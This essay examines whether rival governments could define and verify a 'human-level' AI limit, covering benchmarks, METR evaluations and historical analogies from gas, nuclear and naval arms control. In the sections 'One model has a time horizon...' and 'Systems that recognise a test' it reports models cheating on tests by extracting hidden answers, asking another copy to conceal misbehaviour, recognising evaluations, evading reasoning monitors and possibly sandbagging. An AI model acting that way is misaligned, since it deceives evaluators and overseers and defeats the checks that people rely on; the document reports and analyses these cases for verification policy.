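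Both readers had the same language, the same legal system and no foreign rival to suspect. American and Chinese officials would work from two translations, and each side would know that the other stood to gain from reading the definition in its own favor.

The two Senate bills also set thresholds for training compute, which require no judgement about human ability. Stan reports that the Sanders–Casar pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and S. 2938 would require developers to submit systems above 10²⁶ for testing. If training Astra took about 10²⁷ operations, as is typical of the most advanced models, that is about a hundred times the first threshold and ten times the second. In that case, the pause would stop work on a similar successor whether or not people judged it to be human-level. A clearer definition of superintelligence would not satisfy every opponent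 of the ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, but objected to a permanent and unilateral ban.

### Precise lines drift away from the danger

Replacing vague words with an exact test is the obvious remedy, but AI researchers who have thought about this see a drawback. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers asked about AI that automates AI research, and whether there should be red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if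 crossed.

The researchers were split on red lines, and even supporters saw difficulties. One former researcher at a leading company called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all the researchers supported measures to make AI development more transparent, and five clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds.

Field and colleagues call the main difficulty the specification problem. The more precisely someone defines a threshold, the less well it captures the intended risk. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. Vague definitions, though, can cover too much. Another participant observed that "self-improvement" could include a compiler, an ordinary program that makes other programs run faster.

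For example, two governments might agree that no AI may reach human level at AI research and, to make this checkable, define that level as reproducing more than half of a set of 20 published experiments within 48 hours. Everyone could then tell who had broken the rule. But a system might fail the test because it is slow at setting up old software, and still be able to invent a much better way to train its successor. Another might pass because its training data included the 20 papers. Developers would also know which test their systems had to fail to comply with the agreement.

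In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check that figure, and it suited a revenue-sharing contract. But it has very little to do with whether a machine can think as well as a person, since a modest system with enough customers might earn that much.

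The interviews are better evidence of what kinds of objection researchers raise than of how common each one is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, many of them through personal recommendations, and a single author developed the categories. The questions were also about automated research, a narrower target than human level. The specification problem should be worse for human level, which covers many more abilities that a test could leave out.

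From Schelling's point of view, drift is less serious than it sounds, because even an arbitrary test score might coordinate two governments very well. The weakness of such a score is that both governments could honour their agreement while the danger grew in areas the test did not measure. A treaty that used the term "human level" without specifying a test would track the danger more closely, but the governments would be more likely to disagree about who had broken it.

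### How law manages with vague words

Lawyers can reply that ordinary law is full of words such as "reasonable" and "dangerous" that nobody can define exactly, yet people mostly obey it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, and doubt about whether roller skates or toy cars count doesn't make the rule useless against cars.

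Like "no vehicles in the park", the rule "no AI beyond human level" has clear cases, and rivals could agree on these now and leave the doubtful ones for later. But delay is much riskier with AI than with a toy car in a park, because the race takes place among the doubtful cases. If advocates of a ban are right, a government that waits until everyone agrees on those cases will act too late.

Lawmakers can also leave a safety margin. Drink-driving laws usually set a blood alcohol limit, even though some people above it could have driven home safely, so that courts don't have to measure how drunk a driver was. Rivals could similarly set their limit well below anything either side considers human level, so that they wouldn't need to agree on exactly where human level is. They would still have to agree on how far below to set it, and countries with the same aim have chosen different alcohol limits.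 A margin therefore works best as a number that the parties negotiate and write down.

Most of all, law depends on someone with the authority to decide what its words mean. The US Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts "in restraint of trade", a phrase that could describe almost any contract. Judges have spent more than a century working out what it means, and they have drawn a few bright lines along the way, such as making price-fixing between competitors illegal without further inquiry. A national regulator could do the same for superintelligence, and the Sanders–Casar bill would create a department and a scientific advisory board that might take on that work.

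Criminal law allows less vagueness. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and the Sanders–Casar bill carries prison sentences of up to 20 years. Prosecutors would probably want a precise threshold of the kind the interviewed researchers distrusted.

Rival governments have no court that can settle a dispute over "human level" against their will. Even the International Court of Justice needs the consent of the states involved, and a government that expects to lose can withhold it. But rivals can agree on an arbiter for a single purpose. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The two companies disagreed about a great deal, and neither had to accept the other's definition. Unlike rival governments, though, they had a contract that national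 courts could enforce.

A panel appointed by the United States and China could help even without enforcement, because both governments would see the same public verdict. They could coordinate on that verdict and leave "human level" loosely defined, so the panel could respond to dangers that a fixed test would miss.

The governments would still have to decide what happens when the panel is split. If each appoints three of the six members, a tie is likely in the cases that matter. Permitting a system after a tied vote would favour whichever side is ahead, because its appointees could protect its systems, while forbidding it would let either side halt the other's work at will. A neutral seventh member would break ties, but both governments would have to trust that person's judgement on a matter they consider vital to their security. They would also have to give the panel access to their most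 valuable systems.

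## Does AI progress pause at human level, and can a crossing be measured?

If AI systems stalled for several years at about human level, rivals would have an obvious place to stop and plenty of time to agree on it, even if "human level" were only vaguely defined. If progress continued gradually, they would need measurements to tell whether a system had crossed the limit.

### How long machines took to overtake people

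The research group AI Impacts (2020) worked out how long AI took to cross the range of human ability in several single fields.

| Field | Range crossed | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years, ending in 2017 |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner to superhuman | About 21 years, 1998 to 2018 |
| ImageNet (labelling photographs) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

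AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the human range at ratings from about 800, for a beginner, to 2882, the highest on record. Programs crossed that range at an average of about 42 points a year. Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 42-point advantage can expect to score about 56 per cent. So in an average year, the best new program would only slightly have outscored the previous year's.

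Programs didn't pause at the top of the human range either. Chess programs kept improving for another 11 years, up to the strongest program of 2020. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that Go programs improved for three more years after overtaking the best professionals.

This history counts against Bostrom's prediction that AI will pass quickly through the human range, at least in single fields, since chess programs took about half a century to get from the level of a weak human player to that of the best. If general AI were that slow, governments would have decades to negotiate, but they would face the small-steps problem every year. These cases are a poor guide to speed, though, because companies now spend far more on AI than chess programmers did.

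Even in a game, people can disagree about when AI crossed human level. Korzekwa (2020) dates superhuman StarCraft programs to 2018, while AI Impacts, in its short summary, describes them as reaching a "high professional level". The top of the human range can also move. AI Impacts thinks the chess record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. A limit tied to the best human would rise as people learned from AI.

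### Steady progress on a scale with no people on it

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, covers a much broader range of skills by combining a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The best model's score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI later found a straight-line rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

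So progress sped up and then held its pace. The index can't show whether AI passed human level along the way, because no score on it marks human level. Two AI models anchor the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, which publishes a chart of the index. Epoch also recalculates the index as it adds models and tests, which can move earlier scores by a few points, so a limit of 160 might mean something slightly different a year later.

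The gaps between successive leading models' scores are small compared with the uncertainty in each score. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.67 in December 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 140.92 to 143.72. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a new record of 144.63 in March 2025, but its interval of 142.62 to 147.29 overlaps with o1's. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.06 in April, and its interval of 145.34 to 148.51 lies entirely above o1's. An observer could therefore be fairly confident that models improved over the four months, but much less confident about any single step.

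Even calling progress steady assumes that each point on the scale represents the same increase in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that degrees Celsius are equal in this way but the points on any measure of AI are not. A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better.

A test can show a sudden jump even when the underlying progress is gradual. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it completes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes 82 per cent. The same improvement would look much larger if a company reported success on whole tasks instead of success per step.

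Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent several months investigating how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) says about 80 per cent of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research.

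Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He says Anthropic's internal models rule this out. A foreign government that followed only public releases could therefore have missed the acceleration.

### Past the line and short of it at once

Like the invented system in the table of 100 tasks, real systems have jagged capability, which means they are better than people at some things and worse at others. The scores for GPT-6 Astra below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

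| Test | What the model has to do | Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Build working attacks on software | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with many steps | 41.4% |

These percentages alone don't show where Astra does better or worse than people. A score of 41 per cent could beat most office workers, and most people would score close to zero on the mathematics. Newer models are still improving on the weaker results. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. By OpenAI's figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost.

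The clearest evidence that AI still trails people comes from work that needs judgement. METR is best known for a chart of the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

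But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI capability varies even within one occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents succeed 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models. Between March and October, their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent.

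A work week is at least ten times as long as those research tasks, although METR's headline figures also refer to tasks that a model completes about half the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He attributes this to benchmarks tending to use tidy tasks that a computer can mark. If he is right, a limit based on benchmarks would take effect well before AI matched human researchers at their jobs. Governments could cite METR's chart as a reason to stop or AI's performance on work inside companies as a reason to continue.

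Whether an AI is above human level also depends on the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that human experts need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It then estimated the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement, with the agent doing better below that budget and the human above it. For the six models tested, all older than Astra, this budget ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best of them was therefore above human level with $1,000 to spend and below it with $10,000, though METR considers its estimate of the cost of human work very uncertain.

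### Why imitation might have stopped AI at human level

The most plausible reason to expect a plateau at human level is that language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote, and someone who imitates people perfectly does no better than they do. Yudkowsky replied that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found another way past the plateau in models they trained to play chess.

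Their models learned only from written records of games, by predicting the next move. The researchers trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. The first two models both reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player in their training data. The third did not clearly surpass the players it learned from.

The gain came from low-temperature sampling, which makes a model favour the moves it already rates most likely. Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of weak players find the best move, and 10 per cent choose each of six bad ones. A model that imitates them exactly plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. To lower the temperature to *T*, a developer raises each move's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add to 100 per cent. The model then plays the best move 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5,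 and 98 per cent of the time at 0.25.

The model favours the most common choice among its teachers, so their different mistakes cancel out. If the other 60 per cent of players all made the same mistake, a model sampled at a temperature of 0.25 would make it about 84 per cent of the time. Imitation can therefore produce a player better than any of its teachers, but it won't correct an error that most of them share.

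Reinforcement learning can get past shared errors because it rewards results instead of resemblance to people. Suppose a model solves a hard mathematics problem in 2 per cent of its attempts. If it tries 1,000 times, a program marks about 20 answers correct, and the developer adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind those answers more likely. After many rounds on many problems, the model may solve problems that no person has solved. This requires only that the model occasionally succeeds at the start and that the program marks its answers correctly.

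Epoch AI notes that progress accelerated around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Since September 2024, models without step-by-step reasoning have kept improving, but by 6 points a year on its index, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. The slower rate isn't a clean measure of progress from imitation alone, because developers also use reinforcement learning on many of those models.

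Reinforcement learning works less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. If AI stalls anywhere, it will probably be there. Rivals would find this an awkward place to stop, because AI might already be far beyond people in programming and mathematics. They would also struggle to tell when the stall had ended, because work that a computer can't score is hard to test as well as hard to train for. METR had to ask its own employees whether the evaluations that models designed were useful, and employees of a Chinese laboratory might have judged those evaluations differently.

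### One model scores 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

Even if rivals agreed on a test and a maximum score, they could get very different results from the same model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores under two harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to a test.

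Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. It scored 99.9 per cent, and the run cost about $7,000 less.

Developers can also set how much reasoning a model does. Across those settings, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. A treaty that capped scores at 90 per cent would have permitted or banned Astra depending on which harness the inspectors used.

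ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the adapter to measure what a model can do with its maker's tools. A rival worried about danger should care more about the adapter score, because a developer will use whatever works best. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use. Inspectors would probably need each company's help to find out what its model could do.

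A developer may not know how capable its own model is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Sol did much better once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its conversations. A developer could therefore comply with a limit one month and exceed it the next by changing two settings, without training a new model.

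Misreading can also make progress look larger than it was. News outlets compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and the comparable score for Astra is 62.7 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its coverage made the same mistake.

That is still a large jump, and ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change". A jump on a public test might help rivals coordinate, as the thermometer over Harvard Square could help students, even if the underlying progress was gradual. But rivals would see the jump only after somebody had built the model, and they might disagree about what it meant. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, yet it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed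 and predictable.

### One model has a time horizon of 11 hours or 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time. It used over 100 coding tasks that took humans from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored cheating attempts.

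| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as in METR's original chart, models would take about a year and a half to improve that much. If rivals had set a limit of 40 hours, Sol would have been under it by METR's usual rule and over it by either of the others.

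Each way of counting can be defended. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so counting the theft as success would exaggerate its usefulness as a programmer. But finding a way around the tester's restrictions is also a skill, and perhaps the one a government worried about losing control should fear most. METR considered none of the figures robust, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models. That judgment seems sensible, but a government that suspected its rival of cheating on a treaty would have little reason to accept it.

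Other choices besides scoring also affect the result. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and that time horizons are much shorter at 80 per cent. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR based the human times on a small, biased sample of its peers. The estimates are also noisy. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of what it couldn't do.

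Harder tasks and repeated testing can reduce noise, but rivals would still have to decide whether cheating counts and which harness to use. ARC Prize could run Astra a thousand times with each harness and still have two very different scores. If rivals agreed on those rules in advance, they would have a shared number, but it would be reliable only if the system tried equally hard in the test and outside it.

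### Systems that recognise a test

METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI told METR that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

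GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising evaluations, according to the OpenAI safety document that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Evaluators disagreed about its knowledge of biological threats. Mowshowitz reports that it scored slightly worse on some of OpenAI's own tests, that Sequitur Research found large improvements, and that SecureBio found mixed results.

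Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluators' disagreement alone doesn't establish this, since they used different tests and the model may really have become worse at some tasks. But an inspector with only the scores would have trouble telling a weak model from one that was holding back.

A treaty would make this problem worse by changing what developers want. Developers now advertise high scores, so testers mostly watch for inflated ones. Under a capability cap, a developer near the limit would want a low score and could train its system to perform badly whenever it recognised the inspectors' test. Inspectors could compare test results with records of the system's everyday work. METR says checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

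### What an inspector can tell a rival

METR had unusually good access at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together.

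Insiders may disagree about whether a company has crossed even its own threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, read the policy and her colleagues' report and thought that Anthropic had apparently already crossed it. A foreign government would have to make the same judgement with less information and less trust in the people who had seen more.

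Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Those developers include the rivals that an inspection would have to convince.

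## How lines of this kind have held in war, arms control and biology

AI capability rises through the human range without an obvious break, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether a system was above or below human level. This might not matter if a limit needs only a shared belief that the line exists, but it matters a great deal if the line must also mark a natural break. Governments and scientists have worked under limits on poison gas, nuclear weapons, warships and human embryos. These cases differ in whether the line marked a difference in kind, who set it, whether others could see a breach, and what weakened it.

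### Gas and tear gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas and germs in war. Its wording on gas came from the peace treaties of the First World War, which described gas warfare as already prohibited, although both sides had used gas for most of the war. Countries could still make and store gas, and in practice they could use it in reply to a gas attack. Britain, France and Germany assured each other in 1939 that they would keep to the Protocol (Meselson, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, 1969). The United States had not ratified it, but President Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use gas first.

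Soldiers generally know when they have been gassed, and in Europe both sides could have retaliated. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an American government paper, lists three users of lethal gas after the First World War: Italy in Ethiopia, Japan in China, and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) in Yemen. None of their opponents could retaliate on the same scale, so fear of retaliation probably did much to prevent the use of gas in Europe. Meselson also credits revulsion and the generals' doubts about whether gas was useful, but he thinks the Protocol gave the belligerents a clear standard to follow.

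A similar understanding about bombing cities failed during the same war. In September 1939 Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians in undefended cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month, but Britain and Germany mostly spared each other's cities until the middle of 1940. The line was hard to see because cities contain docks and factories, and bombers aiming at a dock often hit the houses around it. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London, probably by mistake. British bombers attacked Berlin the next night, and the Blitz began within two weeks. Both sides feared retaliation here too, so fear alone doesn't explain why they kept to the rule on gas. But air forces expected far more from bombing than armies expected from gas.

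The definition of "gas" was also open to dispute. In 1930 Britain declared that the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas, and France, China and the Soviet Union were among those that agreed. The United States was reluctant to give up the wartime use of a gas that its police used at home. Both sides stockpiled tear gas in the Second World War but didn't use it in combat, and American commanders who asked to use it in Korea never got permission.

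*The Military Value and Political Implications of the Use of Riot Control Agents in Warfare*, written around 1970, traces how the United States gradually came to use tear gas in Vietnam. In December 1964 American forces dropped grenades of CS, a tear gas, in two attempts to rescue prisoners. In March 1965 the US government acknowledged that chemicals were in use in Vietnam, setting off what *Chemical Warfare in Vietnam* calls a storm of protest. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said he did not expect gas to be used in ordinary military operations, and American forces stopped using it for five months.

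In September 1965 a Marine commander used the tear gas CS to clear a tunnel where he believed women and children were sheltering with Viet Cong fighters. About 400 people came out, 17 of them armed Viet Cong, and none of the noncombatants was hurt. A board of inquiry approved his decision, and the US government soon let commanders use CS much like any other weapon. Military purchases of CS for Southeast Asia rose from 253,000 pounds in fiscal year 1965 to more than 6 million in 1969. Troops spread most of it over base camps, bunkers and trails to keep the enemy out, and sometimes used it to drive enemy soldiers from cover before air strikes. They rarely used it mainly to spare civilians, because villagers had usually left before the fighting began.

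The tunnel was a good case for an exception, but the exception soon covered uses unrelated to rescue. Officials also had several names for the gas. Process History, a blog on American history, mentions "tear gas", "nonlethal" and "riot control agents", each of which suggests a slightly different rule. Britain, which was using CS in Northern Ireland, announced that the Protocol covered CN, an older tear gas, but not CS.

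These quarrels support Schelling's view that "some gas" is much harder to agree on than "no gas". But American forces in Vietnam used tear gas and still kept to the rule against lethal gas, although they had a large stock of nerve agents and the enemy could not have retaliated with any. Tear gas had come before lethal gas in the First World War, Ethiopia and Manchuria, and reportedly in Yemen.

Governments later clarified the limits of the Geneva Protocol by explicitly addressing the doubtful case, riot control agents such as tear gas. In December 1969 the United Nations General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the Protocol covered all toxic chemicals in war. When the United States ratified the Protocol in 1975, President Gerald Ford ordered that its forces could use riot control agents in war only with advance presidential approval. The Trench's *'Tear-gas': authorised at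 home, banned in war?* reprints the order. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then prohibited the use of riot control agents "as a method of warfare". This ended the debate, according to Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas*.

The repair did not end violations. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. Iraq had used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria's government used sarin against its own people in 2013. As in Ethiopia, the victims could not retaliate with chemical weapons of their own.

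### Nuclear weapons as small as ordinary ones

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, more than a thousand times that of any conventional bomb of its day. This gap closed within about fifteen years. In 1961 the US Army deployed the Davy Crockett, a small launcher for a nuclear warhead with a yield of roughly 10 to 20 tons. The most powerful conventional bomb the United States has used in combat, dropped in Afghanistan in 2017, had a yield of about 11 tons.

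Senior American officials wanted the distinction to disappear. In his Nobel lecture, Schelling follows their efforts through the 1950s:

- In February 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States should break down this "false distinction".
- In October he said that it must somehow remove the taboo on using nuclear weapons, and weeks later a policy document described them as being "as available for use as other munitions".
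- In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

Schelling reads the policy document as rhetoric, because officials who have to declare that a taboo is over evidently still feel it. He also notes that a tacit convention can be harder to destroy than a written one, since there is no document to tear up. By 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was saying that "there is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon", and he cited the 19 years since anyone had used one as part of the reason.

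Nobody seems to have planned the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. Schelling doesn't recall American leaders in the Korean War worrying much about the precedent they would set by using them. He had argued in the 1960s that a government that wanted to be free to use them later would have had strong reason to use them in Korea, even without a military need. Dulles saw this logic in 1954, when he and Admiral Arthur Radford discussed using atomic bombs to save the French at Dien Bien Phu. Part of the attraction was that doing so might make such bombs internationally acceptable.

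Once the line existed, people defended it even where crossing it might have looked harmless. The neutron bomb was a small weapon that would kill mainly by radiation and do less damage to buildings. Opponents argued that commanders would be tempted to use it because it seemed milder, which would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. A 1970s proposal was to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. All the arms controllers and energy analysts Schelling knew of rejected it without feeling any need to give reasons.

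Both superpowers spent heavily to make the line against using nuclear weapons easier to keep. In the 1960s the United States pressed its allies to build up conventional forces in Europe. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war there could stay non-nuclear, yet it bought aircraft that could carry conventional bombs and would have been useless in a nuclear war. Schelling calls this genuine arms control, even though the Soviet Union never admitted to taking part.

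### Norms, deterrence and small bombs

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) that deterrence was a wrong or incomplete explanation of why nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Her best evidence is that nuclear states fought opponents without nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam, the Falklands and Afghanistan, and did not use their own even when they lost.

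*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) credits the nuclear taboo to the movement against nuclear weapons, the United Nations and states without the bomb, which pressed for restraint against the wishes of the American government. The stalemate between the superpowers became important only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had begun to form. Tannenwald accepts that "no nuclear weapons" can be described as a focal point, but adds that focal points "are not natural or intrinsic". In her account, people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then maintain it while engineers made smaller bombs.

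Opinion surveys raise doubts about how strong the nuclear taboo is. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans' views on a hypothetical strike against al-Qaeda depended mostly on whether a nuclear weapon would work better than a conventional one. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews later surveys, some of which found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. Others found that support for nuclear use fell when people heard about its disadvantages or were reminded of the laws of war. The surveys are weak evidence about leaders, who would have to face allies, enemies and the historical record after a real strike.

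Goddard and Larkin think recent research on deterrence fails to separate two explanations, the damage that retaliation would do and the likelihood that the enemy would retaliate. Research on norms does separate the belief that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves from the objection to killing civilians, but they say it overlooks how people argue over which norm applies. These distinctions matter for accurate low-yield weapons, which could destroy a military target and kill few civilians.

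| Why a leader might hold back | Does the reason still apply to a small, precise nuclear weapon? |
| --- | --- |
| Retaliation would do unacceptable damage | Less, because both sides might expect a smaller exchange |
| The enemy would really carry out its threat to retaliate | Yes, because a smaller reply is easier to believe |
| Nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves | Yes |
| Killing civilians is wrong | Less, if the weapon spares them |

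A government might also defend a precise nuclear strike as the humane choice, using the rule that protects civilians to weaken the rule against using nuclear weapons. Supporters of tear gas made that kind of argument during the Vietnam War.

The nuclear taboo covered even the low-yield Davy Crockett, which suggests that at least part of the restraint applies to nuclear weapons as a kind, regardless of the damage they do. Deterrence could also explain this if leaders feared that any nuclear explosion would lead to larger ones, and the historical record can't fully separate the two explanations.

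People also disagree about whether the line is weakening. President Vladimir Putin has made nuclear threats since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and The Economist ran an article headlined *Russia's invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo*. *Why the Nuclear Taboo Is Stronger Than Ever* (2025) takes the opposite view. *House of Cards*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the norm against use broadly supported but increasingly contested. Threats test the taboo, but they also depend on it, since a threat to use an ordinary weapon would be less frightening.

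### Warships measured by the ton

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no difference in kind on which to base their limits. At the Washington conference in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the leading navies stop building battleships at once, scrap many of those they had, and freeze their relative strengths. The delegates soon disagreed about which ships already existed. Hughes wanted to scrap Japan's *Mutsu* as unfinished, but Japan insisted it was finished. Japan kept it, and in return the Americans completed two more battleships and the British built two new ones.

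The treaty of 1922 and its successor of 1930 then set limits by weight and gun size.

| Type of ship | Limit | What navies did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battleships | 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns for each ship, with total tonnage for the US, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3 | Mostly complied until the mid-1930s |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns for each ship, with no limit on total tonnage until 1930 | Built many ships right at the limit |
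| Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons | None until 1930 | Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to fit the exemption |
| Light cruisers (from 1930) | 6.1-inch guns | Japan built the *Mogami* class with fifteen such guns, then replaced them with ten 8-inch guns |

Few cruisers had been close to 10,000 tons before the treaty set that limit, and navies then treated it as a target. The *Mogami* shows how a system can comply when inspected and exceed the limit after a planned modification. A developer could similarly add tools to an AI model after the inspectors had left.

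Other countries could see that a battleship was being built but could not easily determine its exact weight. When an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* in 1936, it went into dry dock at Gibraltar, where the British found that it weighed well over 10,000 tons. Germany declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it was nearly a fifth heavier. Japan built the *Yamato*, at over 60,000 tons, behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated the size of its guns for most of the war.

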